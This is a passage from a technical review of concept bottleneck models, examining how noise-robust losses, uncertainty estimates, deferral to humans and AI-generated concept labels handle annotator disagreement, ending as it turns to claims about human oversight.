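CPO gives surprising labels more relative weight, but most noise-robust losses give them less. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) explains that mean absolute error, 1 − p, is robust because it reduces the gradient from examples the model gets wrong, whose labels might be corrupted. Generalised cross-entropy, (1 − p^k) / k, lies between mean absolute error and ordinary cross-entropy. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth, 2025) gives 0.7 as the recommended k for most problems.

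The table compares how strongly a single label influences the raw concept score under each loss. The last column shows the score that minimises each loss, given enough data, when 60% of the labels for similar images are "red". All figures are calculated from the formulas.

| Loss | Pull of a label the model gives 90% | Pull of a label the model gives 10% | Score when 60% of labels say "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
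| Cross-entropy | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| CPO | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

Training with mean absolute error pushes a model to predict the majority label with complete confidence. This is ideal if every bird in a group has a red belly and 40% of the labels are random errors. But if the bellies are rufous and 40% of annotators don't count rufous as red, the labels are the same, so the model wrongly becomes completely confident in the majority's definition of red despite substantial disagreement.

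Pellegrino and colleagues go further with Piecewise-zero Loss, which ignores any label to which the model gives a probability below a cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 20% and 15% of annotators call a certain shade red. After an initial period of ordinary training, the model will give "red" a probability of about 15% for that shade. The loss then ignores the "red" labels, and the remaining labels push the probability towards 0. In tests on standard image collections, none of which used CBMs, this loss and a related one were better than existing losses at finding label errors in nearly all experiments. Some of the wrong labels came from real annotators, but the tests counted every label that differed from the original as an error.

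Jinadu and Ding (2023), in *Noise Correction on Subjective Datasets*, looked for this problem in real disagreements about hate speech and emotion. They studied a method that treats high-loss labels as probably wrong and partly replaces them with the model's own guess. High-loss labels were only slightly more likely to be minority opinions. On the hate-speech data, 49% of high-loss labels matched the majority, compared with 55% of low-loss labels. On the emotion data, the figures were 49% and 53%. Discounting high-loss labels would therefore remove some minority readings and nearly as many majority ones. Jinadu and Ding instead gave each annotator a separate output and added a setting for how strongly the model's guess counts. A consistent minority reading should then have a lower loss, because the model compares it with the same annotator's other labels.

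Merging annotators' labels may also cause a high loss. Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024) found in *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* that models trained on merged labels had low confidence on texts that people disagreed about. Researchers had previously treated such texts as mislabelled. Training on each annotator's labels instead raised the models' confidence on these texts.

None of the tests of SAM or CPO used recorded disagreement between annotators. Even the certainty-based flips were made on the assumption that doubtful labels are much more likely to be wrong, but Saralajew and colleagues found that CUB workers' answers conflicted with the voted labels almost as often when the workers were certain as when they were unsure. These losses also cannot detect when most annotators share a definition that differs from the user's, because the labels agree with one another, so the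 model learns them easily and none of them looks surprising.

Before choosing a robust loss, a developer needs to know whether a concept has one correct answer. Chew and colleagues propose a statistical check of whether the labels look like measurements of a single truth or reflect stable differences between annotators. Merging labels and discounting outliers is reasonable if there is a single truth. If annotators differ in stable ways, the result supports modelling each annotator or predicting the full range of answers.

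## Models that represent disagreement or decide when to ask a person

A standard CBM produces one score per concept, and a score of 0.6 for "red belly" can have two causes. People may be split 60 to 40 on whether this shade is red, and the model may have learned the split correctly. Or everyone would call the belly red, but the model has seen too few similar birds to be confident. More training data would help only in the second case. Some newer CBMs have extra outputs meant to distinguish the two cases, and others can pass a concept to a person instead of predicting it.

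Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, give a precise definition of the two kinds of uncertainty. Let p* be the share of competent annotators who would say yes if there were infinitely many of them, and let p be the model's score. Then

aleatoric uncertainty = H(p*), and epistemic uncertainty = KL(p* ‖ p),

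where H is entropy and KL measures how far the model's score is from the annotators' share. If p* and p are both 0.6, the aleatoric uncertainty is 0.67 (using natural logarithms) and the epistemic uncertainty is 0. If p* is 1 and p is 0.6, they are 0 and 0.51. The model outputs 0.6 both times, so nobody can tell from the score alone which case it is.

### Uncertainty inside the model

*Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2023) addresses evidence that is hidden or unclear, such as a tail outside the picture. Its model, ProbCBM, represents each concept as a normal distribution over possible positions instead of a single point. It also learns a reference point for "present" and another for "absent". To score a concept, it samples positions from the distribution, gives each a probability that depends on which reference point is closer, and averages the results.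 The width of the distribution measures the model's uncertainty. A score of 0.5 can therefore come from a narrow distribution midway between the reference points or from a wide one that covers both.

According to *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026), this uncertainty rises on CUB and AwA2 when something obscures the relevant part of the image, and higher uncertainty is associated with lower accuracy. But in a small random sample of test images, Penaloza and colleagues found that ProbCBM often had low uncertainty even for concepts that were hard to see.

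Neither finding is about disagreement between people. Kim and colleagues trained ProbCBM on one yes/no label per concept, and the concept loss compares only the final score with that label. The labels don't show whether two people looking at the same belly would answer differently.

Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, model how concepts vary together. Their model predicts a mean raw score for every concept and a covariance for every pair, so that correcting one concept also changes the others. When a person corrects concept j, the mean for another concept i becomes

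old mean of i + (covariance of i and j / variance of j) × (corrected score of j − old mean of j).

Suppose the mean raw scores are −1 for "mainly yellow" and −0.5 for "yellow crown", or probabilities of about 27% and 38%. Both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.8. If someone corrects "mainly yellow" to a raw score of 2, the mean for "yellow crown" rises by 2.4 (0.8 × 3), from −0.5 to 1.9, or a probability of about 87%.

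This saves work when the correction is right. But if the person defines yellow differently, their definition also affects concepts they never looked at. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, a correction also changes extra variables that have no names, so the person cannot check them. The covariances describe which attributes tend to occur together, not which annotators tend to agree.

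Another way to estimate uncertainty is to train several concept predictors and compare their scores. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) did this on CUB and found that predictions were more often wrong when the predictors disagreed. For one photograph of a groove-billed ani, five predictors scored "grey legs" at 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99, and the model named the wrong species. The average, 0.52, is about what a good model would output if people were evenly split, but the predictors' disagreement may have nothing to do with disagreement among people.

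Conversely, predictors can give similar scores for a concept on which people disagree. If 60% of annotators call rufous bellies red, five well-trained predictors that learned from the annotators' vote shares will all score a rufous belly at about 0.6.

### How CREDENCE works

To predict disagreement between people, a model needs data about it. CREDENCE, the credal CBM that Mukherjee and colleagues tested on CEBaB's restaurant reviews, has a separate output for this purpose. It processes a review in five steps:

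1. A pretrained language model, which stays fixed during training, turns the text into a list of numbers.
2. Five small networks, called heads, use these numbers to score every concept. All five learn from the same recorded labels, but they differ in size and other settings so that they make different mistakes.
3. The lowest and highest of the five scores form an interval for each concept. This is a simple example of a credal set, a set of probabilities that the model treats as possible.
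4. The variance of the five scores serves as the epistemic uncertainty.
5. A separate head predicts the aleatoric uncertainty. On CEBaB, it learns from annotators' "unknown" answers. It needs no annotator data at test time.

Suppose the five heads score "service is praised" at 0.55, 0.60, 0.62, 0.68 and 0.75. The interval runs from 0.55 to 0.75, the mean is 0.64 and the variance is about 0.005. The label predictor f uses only the mean to choose the final label.

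CREDENCE can also calculate how far the intervals could move the final scores. If "service is praised" has a weight of 2 for a positive rating and an interval from 0.55 to 0.75, and "noise is a problem" has a weight of −1 and an interval from 0.1 to 0.4, the total lies between 2 × 0.55 − 0.4 = 0.7 and 2 × 0.75 − 0.1 = 1.4.

The table shows two rank correlations on CEBaB. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the cases in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

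| Model | Aleatoric uncertainty and annotators' "unknown" rate | Epistemic uncertainty and wrong final predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.341 | 0.156 |
| Ensemble of five CBMs | 0.356 | 0.189 |
| CREDENCE without the aleatoric head | 0.356 | 0.285 |
| CREDENCE with an aleatoric head trained without annotator data | 0.523 | 0.279 |
| CREDENCE | 0.785 | 0.287 |

Without the aleatoric head, CREDENCE predicts the "unknown" rate no better than the ordinary ensemble, which was the best of the existing methods. Its advantage therefore comes from the head, mostly from training it on "unknown" answers. None of the existing methods had this training, so the gap between 0.785 and 0.356 is weak evidence that CREDENCE is a better design. It does show that a model can learn to predict "unknown" answers from the text, and that disagreement between heads is a poor substitute for data from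 annotators.

The results were weaker on other datasets. With the two best encoders, the correlation with annotator disagreement was 0.445 and 0.463 on the hate-speech posts in HateXplain, and 0.198 on GoEmotions, which has 28 emotion labels. The ensemble of CBMs reached 0.271 on HateXplain and 0.118 on GoEmotions.

### "Unknown" is not disagreement

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the aleatoric output identifies text on which "even humans cannot agree". But a high "unknown" rate may just mean that a review doesn't mention the concept. The table compares this rate with the entropy of the answers, which is zero when everyone agrees.

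| Five annotators' answers about the service | "Unknown" rate | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Five "unknown" | 100% | 0 |
| Five "positive" | 0% | 0 |
| Three "positive", two "unknown" | 40% | 0.67 |
| Three "positive", two "negative" | 0% | 0.67 |

A head trained on "unknown" answers should output its highest value for the first row, where nobody disagrees, and its lowest for the last row, where annotators directly contradict each other.

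CREDENCE's own results suggest that it largely detects whether a review mentions the concept. The correlation was highest for noise (0.83), which reviews mention least, and lowest for food (0.72). Reviews with high aleatoric uncertainty averaged 4.2 words, while the others averaged 12.1. Two of the high-uncertainty reviews were "Disappointing." (0.89) and "Been there many times." (0.98). Neither mentions food, service, ambiance or noise, so five annotators could easily agree on "unknown" for all four.

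This affects what a developer should do with the output. Mukherjee and colleagues divide reviews into four groups by splitting each kind of uncertainty at its median.

| Epistemic uncertainty | Aleatoric uncertainty | Recommended action | Accuracy of the final prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Accept the prediction | 78.8% |
| High | Low | Collect more training data | 56.6% |
| Low | High | Send to a person | 85.7% |
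| High | High | Make no prediction | 65.3% |

The model is most accurate on the reviews it would send to a person. Mukherjee and colleagues explain that the aim is to involve people where they might reasonably disagree with the majority label, rather than to catch mistakes. That would be a good reason if the aleatoric output measured conflict. But if it mostly identifies short reviews that don't mention the concepts, people would spend their time on easy cases such as "Disappointing." And because the cutoff is the median, about half of all reviews count as ambiguous, however much annotators disagree.

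In their related paper, Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues instead trained the aleatoric head on the entropy of the annotators' answers. This fixes the problem in the first row of the table, because five "unknown" answers have zero entropy. The head's output correlated with this entropy at 0.74 on CEBaB, 0.68 on HateXplain and 0.68 on GoEmotions. The best existing method reached 0.45, 0.40 and 0.33, in that order. They acknowledge that a high correlation is "expected" when the head is trained on the same measure.

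The main CEBaB result may also depend on a training penalty that pushes the two kinds of uncertainty apart. In separate CEBaB runs without the penalty, the correlation with entropy was only about 0.36, even with all the training data.

Like a vote share, entropy doesn't show who disagrees or why. The head can flag concepts that people are likely to disagree about, but it doesn't identify the definitions behind their different answers.

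### Gains from correcting uncertain concepts

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty help choose which concepts to correct. A program replaced the five most uncertain concepts with their recorded values. On CEBaB, accuracy rose by 18.7 percentage points when the program chose concepts by aleatoric uncertainty and 6.4 points when it chose them by epistemic uncertainty. They conclude that annotators disagree most about the concepts that matter most to the final label, so a person's time is best spent correcting those.

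This conclusion assumes that a contested concept has a correct value. If annotators are split over whether "efficient, I suppose" praises the waiter, the recorded value is at best the majority's answer. A person who reads the remark differently would enter a different value and might get a different rating from the model. The recommendation to send such reviews to people is based on there being several reasonable answers, but only one counts as correct in the experiment.

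The same pattern appeared on SST-2, a collection of film reviews whose concept labels came from a language model. Choosing by aleatoric uncertainty raised accuracy by 19.1 points, compared with 2.1 points for epistemic uncertainty. SST-2 has no record of disagreement between annotators, so the aleatoric head cannot have learned where people disagree.

A more likely explanation is that the head had learned where the concept scores were wrong. For datasets without annotator data, Mukherjee and colleagues describe a loss of the form

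(p − c)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²,

where p is the concept score, c is the recorded value and σ² is the uncertainty that the model predicts. For a given p and c, the loss is smallest when σ² = (p − c)², the squared error of the concept score. If they used this loss on SST-2, the head learned to predict which concepts had the largest errors. Replacing those with recorded values should help whether or not people disagree about them.

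The CEBaB figures also come from a single run, and the paper lists only four concepts for that dataset. Correcting five would mean correcting all of them, so the two ways of choosing concepts should give the same result. The experiment may have counted concepts differently, but until that is clear, the 18.7 points are weak evidence for any rule about which concepts people should check.

### Models that defer to a person

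CREDENCE estimates uncertainty without accounting for whether the person who receives a difficult case would do any better than the model. The Deferring CBM designed by Pugnana and colleagues takes this into account. Each concept predictor can output "present", "absent" or "defer". If it defers, a person supplies the concept value, which the label predictor f then uses. The label predictor can also defer, in which case the person supplies the final label.

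Let d be the cost of asking a person. The loss for each concept is

- 0 if the model answers correctly and 1 if it answers wrongly
- d if the model defers and the person is right, and d + 1 if the person is wrong.

On average, deferring is better when

(chance that the person is wrong) + d < (chance that the model is wrong).

Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being wrong about a bird's leg colour and the person has a 20% chance. If d is 0.05, the expected loss is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 for deferring and 0.30 for answering, so the model should defer. If d is 0.15, the expected loss for deferring rises to 0.35, so the model should answer.

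This loss changes in jumps, so it is hard to minimise directly. Pugnana and colleagues use a smoother loss and prove that, under certain conditions, minimising it also minimises the original. Training requires a recorded label and the person's own answer for each concept. The smoother loss always rewards a high probability for the recorded label. It also rewards a high probability for "defer" when the person's answer matches that label, and for the other outputs when it doesn't.

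Deferring to a person works well if that person is always right. The table shows results on an artificial dataset for a version that could defer concepts but not the final label.

| Cost of asking (d) | Concepts that the model answered itself | Concept accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 23% | 99.6% | 91.9% |
| 0.20 | 50% | 97.4% | 88.5% |
| 0.30 | 84% | 89.3% | 83.5% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 83.9% | 82.6% |

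On CUB, Pugnana and colleagues simulated a person who could be wrong about concepts but always knew the species. They based the simulated concept answers on the CUB workers' confidence ratings, as Collins and colleagues had done. When the penalty for asking was close to zero, the model left almost every species decision to this person and reached almost 100% accuracy. At higher penalties, the full model did no better than a version that could defer species decisions but not concepts. Concept accuracy levelled off at about 95%, and Pugnana and colleagues conclude that deferring concepts to people who may be wrong has no advantage.

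This result probably depends on what counted as a wrong answer. The CUB workers' own answers matched the species-wide votes only about 82% of the time. If the simulated people did about as well, they would be wrong about 18% of the time and the model only 5%, so deferring would rarely be worthwhile, even with no penalty for asking. But people also count as wrong when they correctly describe a bird that is unusual for its species. The model would then learn not to ask people about visible features that the species-wide label gets wrong.

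In one of the paper's examples, a photograph of a sparrow, the model deferred five of the 112 concepts, and the simulated answers changed the prediction from the wrong species to the right one. Grass partly covered the bird's underparts, its back was barely visible and the shape of its bill was unclear. Uncertainty about these concepts is reasonable, but a real person looking at the photograph would have trouble judging them too.

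The simulation also leaves out systematic disagreement. Confidence ratings can indicate how often a worker might be wrong, but not whether the worker consistently excludes rufous from "red". If a real person who defined "red" that way supplied the training answers, a Deferring CBM could learn to ask them about wings but not about red bellies. This would avoid many mismatches with the recorded labels, but it would treat a difference in definition as a lack of skill.

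Pugnana and colleagues assume a single expert, which would tie the model to that person. Someone who uses the model later may define a concept differently and have different strengths. They note that other research has extended deferring systems to several experts, but doing this for a CBM would require concept answers from each expert.

### A separate concept predictor for each annotator

A more direct way to represent disagreement would be to train a separate concept predictor on each annotator's labels. No published CBM appears to do this. The five heads in CREDENCE all learn from the same labels, so they don't represent different annotators. Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues pool the annotators' answers before training. Oesterling and colleagues built one model per annotator in their study of safety labels, but those models all used the same concept values and differed only in the rule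 for getting from concepts to the label.

Such a CBM could have a shared network and a separate concept head for each annotator, like the multi-annotator text models described earlier. The difficulty is deciding whose head to use at test time, when the model has to pass one set of concept values to f.

Averaging the heads or choosing the majority's answer would discard much of the disagreement that the separate heads were meant to keep.

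The developer could instead use the head that best matches the person using the model. The model would then score "red belly" as that person understands the term, so they would have less reason to change the score. This requires some labels from each user, though Kovashka and Grauman's results suggest that a few per concept could be enough to adjust a shared head.

A personal head also needs an f that works with its annotator's definitions. If f was trained on labels from annotators who count rufous as red, it may associate a species that has a rufous belly with "red belly" being present. A head that learned a narrower definition of red would output "absent", and f might then predict the wrong species even though each annotator had applied their own definition consistently. Training f on every annotator's concept values would expose it to both definitions, but it might then rely less on belly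 colour. Training a separate f for each annotator would avoid that but would need more data.

A third possibility is to run f once with each head's values and compare the results. If every head leads to the same species, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If not, the model could show which definition leads to which species.

CREDENCE's intervals cannot replace this comparison, because they let each concept vary independently. Suppose "red belly" adds 2 points to species A, "rufous belly" adds 1.5, and species B has 1 point regardless of belly colour. If one annotator marks the belly as red but not rufous, and another marks it as rufous but not red, A scores 2 points with the first annotator's labels and 1.5 with the second's, so the model predicts A either way. But if each concept has an interval from 0 to 1, A's score ranges from 0 to 3.5. That range includes scores below B's,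 so the annotators' disagreement would wrongly appear able to change the answer to B.

Few of the datasets discussed so far could support such a model. CUB doesn't identify its annotators, and CUB-S has too few photographs per person. DICES comes closer because it has enough labels from each rater, but those labels record whether a response is safe, not the concepts behind that decision.

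## Concept labels produced by AI models instead of people

A separate concept predictor for each annotator would need far more human labels than most datasets contain. Many recent CBMs instead use no human concept labels. A language model writes the list of concepts, and an AI model determines which of them apply to each image or text. This allows developers to build CBMs for tasks where nobody has labelled any concepts, but it also means there are no human annotators whose disagreements could be recorded.

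### From a class name to a concept score

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, built LaBo, an early system of this kind. They prompted the language model GPT-3 for 500 sentences about each class, such as what a horned lark looks like. A second program cut the sentences into short phrases and removed class names. The researchers then kept about 50 phrases per class, preferring those that matched few other classes and covered different features.

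LaBo scores the phrases with CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP turns an image into one list of numbers and a phrase into another. The concept score is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. LaBo trains only the label predictor f.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) describes two other approaches. Label-free CBMs train their own concept predictor to reproduce CLIP's scores. Vision-language-guided CBMs (VLG-CBMs) get yes/no labels from Grounding DINO, a program that draws boxes around objects matching a text description. Debole and colleagues also tested a simpler method, asking a vision-language model whether the image contains the concept.

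People still supply the meanings indirectly, because CLIP's scores for "red" depend on how the writers of its training captions used the word. But nobody recorded how many of those writers would call a rufous belly red. Concept lists can also include concepts that nobody could judge from a photograph. Debole and colleagues found "loud, rasping voice", "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "a trackpad or mouse" in published lists for CUB.

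### One pipeline from start to finish

De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, start from an ordinary classifier that can already identify birds. They expect the features it has learned to be more useful than a language model's guesses. On CUB, their method has four steps:

1. Find the features. The classifier describes each photograph with a list of 512 numbers, a. A small network called a sparse autoencoder converts a into another list, h, and then back into an approximation, â. Training minimises the average of ‖a − â‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of h). The first term preserves information and the second pushes most entries of h to zero. Fewer than eight of the 512 entries are active in a typical photograph, and ideally each one responds to a single visual feature.
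2. Name them. GPT-4.1 receives ten photographs that strongly activate an entry, with the relevant area highlighted, and ten that do not activate it. It writes a short name, such as "black mask across eyes". After removing rarely active entries and merging near-identical names, the researchers had 278 concepts.
3. Label the images. For each concept, GPT-4.1 marks up to about 1,000 photographs as "present" or "absent". It receives them in grids of 25, along with the concept's name and 25 reference photographs.
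4. Train the CBM. The concept predictor learns from these labels and skips any that are missing. A linear f with few non-zero weights then learns to predict the species.

Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or less than $50 for all the birds. The CBM identified 73.7% of species when about five concepts accounted for at least 95% of a class's score. The original classifier identified 76.7%.

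De Santis and colleagues treat each name as a hypothesis about what an entry of h detects, so they do not use h itself as the bottleneck. The finished concept depends on what GPT-4.1 marked as present. The concept scores predicted GPT-4.1's labels on test images well (average AUC 0.90), but the researchers caution that this shows only that the labels are consistent enough to learn.

### One definition in place of several

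A single labelling model gives one answer per image, so its labels contain no disagreement, even though people may disagree about the concept. Suppose, as before, that 60% of people would call a rufous belly red. The concept predictor will learn to score rufous bellies near 1 if the labelling model counts rufous as red, and near 0 if it doesn't. Either way, the score looks confident despite the split among people. A developer using human labels could discover the split by asking more people, but collecting more labels from the same model wouldn't reveal it, because the model would apply the same definition of red.

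The skin-lesion version of this CBM uses concepts such as "blue-white veil" and "multicomponent structure with multiple clustered brown to black dots and globules". GPT-4.1 labeled each concept as present or absent in each image. The readers in the earlier dermoscopy study often disagreed about such features. A user of the CBM would have no way to know that specialists might dispute its labels.

AI models label consistently only up to a point. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that small changes to a prompt can change a language model's labels. Replacing the model can also change the concepts. When De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with the open model InternVL3.5, the new model wrote more generic names and more of them were merged, which left only 195 bird concepts. Yet species accuracy fell only from 73.7% to 71.4%, and the gap nearly disappeared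 when they allowed more concepts per decision. Two developers could therefore get similar accuracy from CBMs that describe the same birds in different terms.

Accuracy is also poor evidence that the labels fit their names. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the concept names in a VLG-CBM with random phrases such as "bird pizza", the model still came close to the ordinary classifier's accuracy using one or two concepts per prediction. The original VLG-CBM method assigns concepts to species in advance and looks for each concept only in photographs of those species, so even a meaningless label reveals the species. When the researchers looked for every concept in every photograph instead, accuracy fell substantially.

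### Comparisons with human labels

Yang and colleagues tested LaBo's concepts on people in 2022. For each concept, three crowd workers saw the ten images that CLIP had scored highest, mixed with two unrelated ones, and selected those that the concept described. Across 11 datasets, they selected an average of 14.1% of the high-scoring images (15.6% for birds). When the ten images instead came from the class that the concept was supposed to describe, they selected 24.0%. Blurry images explain some of the low figures on only two of the datasets.

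Yang and colleagues conclude that the concepts are largely understandable and factual, partly because they did better than phrases from WordNet and Wikipedia on one dataset. The absolute scores are too low to support that conclusion. The workers also agreed with each other only 69.8% of the time. If that figure counts agreement image by image, and workers selected about 20% of images, they would have agreed 68% of the time by selecting at random (0.2² + 0.8²). The concepts may have been too vague for people to apply consistently, so CLIP's errors may not be the only reason for the low scores.

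Debole and colleagues compared three labelling models with existing concept labels. In the table, precision is the share of a model's labels that match the existing ones, and recall is the share of existing labels that the model reproduces. Both are averaged over concepts.

| Labelling model | Artificial shapes: precision / recall | CelebA: precision / recall | CUB: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
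| CLIP | 32% / 30% | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18% / 64% | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% |
| LLaVA | 13% / 13% | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% |

These mismatches mean different things in each dataset. A program drew the artificial shapes, so their labels are exact. Debole and colleagues suspect that the models did badly because such images were rare in their training data. The vocabulary may also have contributed, because it has eight sizes, from "miniscule" to "enormous", and separates "azure" from "blue" and "navy blue". A person who had not seen the program's cut-offs would also get many of these labels wrong.

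The earlier audits raised doubts about CelebA's existing labels, so a model whose labels differ from them may be wrong or may be applying another reasonable definition.

The results look best for birds, but the prompt for LLaVA began by naming the species. As Saralajew and colleagues warned, the name can be enough to predict labels that apply to the whole species. Grounding DINO's figures may have a similar explanation, if the researchers kept the VLG-CBM practice of searching only for concepts assigned to the species.

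In a harder test, De Santis and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's answers with the CUB workers' answers for individual photographs, using 293 attributes and 25 photographs for each. GPT-4.1 matched 65.9% of the workers' answers when given only the attribute's name, 69.5% when it also had reference photographs, and 74.0% when it labelled one photograph at a time. In a related test, it marked an attribute as present in about 20% of the photographs where the worker had marked it absent. If that rate also applied here, the 69.5% figure implies that it missed more than 30% of the attributes that workers had marked present. Some of these mismatches are probably the workers' mistakes.

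Both papers average over all concepts, so they don't show whether the models fail on the concepts that people dispute. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) reports separate results for two concepts in text, "ambition" and "envy". For each concept, four annotators reached a kappa of 0.75, and a language model's labels were 92% accurate. However, the researchers tested the model only on examples where all four annotators agreed or, under certain conditions, three did, so the 92% excludes the most disputed texts.

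The vision models in these comparisons are older than today's best models, which probably miss fewer visible features. But better vision would not settle whether a rufous (reddish-brown) bird should be labeled red.

### Predicting how people will split

A labelling model could still be useful for disputed concepts if it predicted what share of people would say yes, which a developer could then use as a soft label. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested two ways to get such a prediction. One was to ask the model what share of annotators would say yes. The other was to ask it ten times for the most likely human label and count the answers.

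Asking models directly gave better estimates of the split than repeated sampling in more than 90% of comparisons, but repeated sampling was better at identifying the majority's answer. The table gives average results for models of different sizes when asked directly. The correlations are between predicted and actual variance, p(1 − p), where p is the share of annotators who say yes. The errors are the average gaps between the predicted and actual share on disputed items, where the minority made up between a third and a half of annotators.

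| Task | Correlation, language models | Correlation, small model trained on human labels | Error on disputed items, language models | Error, reasoning-trained models | Error, small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.36 | 0.55 | 21 points | 22 points | 26 points |
| Positive emotion | 0.19 | 0.34 | 24 points | 26 points | 17 points |
| Negative emotion | 0.33 | 0.53 | 22 points | 26 points | 19 points |
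| Ambiguous emotion | 0.12 | 0.29 | 19 points | 25 points | 15 points |
| More helpful chatbot reply | 0.18 | 0.02 | 20 points | 24 points | 11 points |

On the disputed items, always answering "50%" would be wrong by at most 17 points, so the language models did worse on average than a constant guess, although such a guess would not help find the disputed items. The small model usually did better, but it needed thousands of items with repeated human labels, which label-free CBMs are designed to avoid.

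The reasoning-trained models had learned from tasks with a single checkable answer, such as mathematics and coding. In a sample of 40 items, Ni and colleagues found that these models' output was usually based on the assumption that all annotators would apply the guidelines the same way. The ordinary models' output more often took into account how people's backgrounds might differ. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may predict disagreement better.

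Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 language models, three human coders and 165 crowd workers apply the same instructions to texts from 14 political science studies. Except for one older model, the language models agreed with the three coders about as often as the coders agreed with each other. The models also disagreed with each other more on texts that divided the coders. Clarifying a vague set of instructions increased agreement among people and between people and models.

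The three coders were the paper's authors, all doctoral students at the same university, so they probably shared more definitions than a wider group would. GPT-5.5 helped write the instructions and was also one of the models tested, although the main findings held for three studies with their original instructions. Nakamura and colleagues recommend using disagreement between models to choose texts for human review. That seems reasonable for a CBM as well, but the evidence covers only text.

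Other studies of text support this finding, with some reservations. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) found that the votes of three models resembled the distribution of human labels, and recommends keeping the votes as soft labels. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes recent evidence of only a partial match that varies by model.

### When several models make the same mistake

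Using several labelling models helps only if they make different mistakes. If three models are each wrong on 20% of images and their errors are independent, their majority vote is wrong on 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%. If all three are wrong on the same images, the vote is still wrong on 20%, and the models never disagree.

*MultiSoc-4D* (2026) gives some reason to expect different models to make the same errors. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok assigned each label to very similar proportions of Bengali social media posts. All four relied heavily on default answers. Overall, 65.3% of sentiment labels were "neutral" and 96.4% of sarcasm labels were "no". The paper attributes this to the instructions more than to any one model. However, similar proportions do not prove that the models mislabelled the same posts, and most posts may really not be sarcastic.

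Disagreement between models tells a developer more than agreement does. If one model counts rufous (reddish-brown) feathers as red and another does not, the developer knows to check the definition of red. An ornithologist could still object to a label that every model agrees on, because the models may all have learned the same common usage.

### Adding a few human labels

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, combine a vision-language model with a small number of expert labels. The vision-language model turns every image into a list of numbers, and experts label the concepts in a small share of the images. A statistical method called a Gaussian process then predicts each concept in a new image from the labelled images most similar to it. The similarity between images with lists z and z′ is

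α² exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ρ²),

where ρ sets how quickly the influence of a labelled image fades with distance and α sets the overall scale. The method also estimates its own uncertainty, which helps to choose which concepts an expert should label next. With expert labels for as little as 1% of the data, it predicted concepts more accurately than CBMs that relied on a vision-language model alone.

The method treats the expert labels as trustworthy, so it would spread one expert's definition of "red belly" across the whole dataset. But because it needs so few labels, asking several people takes less work. In a dataset of 5,000 images, 1% is 50. Five people could label a concept in all 50 with 250 answers, a twentieth of what one person would need to label it in the full dataset. The developer could then see which concepts people dispute before training the model on anyone's definition.

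## What inspection and correction can establish when people disagree about concepts

Developers who recommend CBMs to doctors, content moderators and AI companies argue that people can oversee the models through their concepts. Disagreement about concepts can weaken this argument, and how much depends on what a developer claims oversight can achieve.

### Claims made for CBMs

*Learning a Clinically-Relevant Concept Bottleneck for Lesion Detection in Breast Ultrasound* (Bunnell, Glaser and colleagues, 2024) describes a CBM that predicts cancer from five features of a lesion, such as its shape and margin. According to the paper, radiologists can "easily review" the model's predictions and "potentially fix errors in real time". *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, states that CBMs in general let clinicians check whether a prediction is "supported by appropriate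 morphological evidence" and correct wrong concepts. According to *Translating Features to Findings*, a review of AI for melanoma, pathologists can verify or contest a CBM's reasoning.

Developers make similar claims for language models. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, add a layer of named concepts to existing models, including a chatbot that detects toxic requests. They write that users can "transparently identify harmful content, steer model behavior" and make the model unlearn unwanted concepts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, present Steerling-8B, a language model trained with a library of 33,732 named concepts. A user can trace an output to its concepts, then strengthen or weaken a concept to change the model's behaviour without retraining. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models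 For protein design* (2024) calls its design "controllable-interpretable-debuggable".

Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, apply concept bottlenecks to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training to teach it to give answers people prefer. Their model bases its score on ten concepts, including helpfulness, honesty and safety. They call it a step towards "transparent, auditable, and human-aligned" reward models.

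These works make up to three claims: that a person can understand a decision from its concepts, that they can correct the decision by changing those concepts, and that high concept accuracy shows that a model is suitable for such oversight. Developers rarely state the last claim openly. But Laguna and colleagues measure interpretability by concept accuracy, and conclude that the training method with the highest concept accuracy gives the most interpretable model.

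### Understanding a decision

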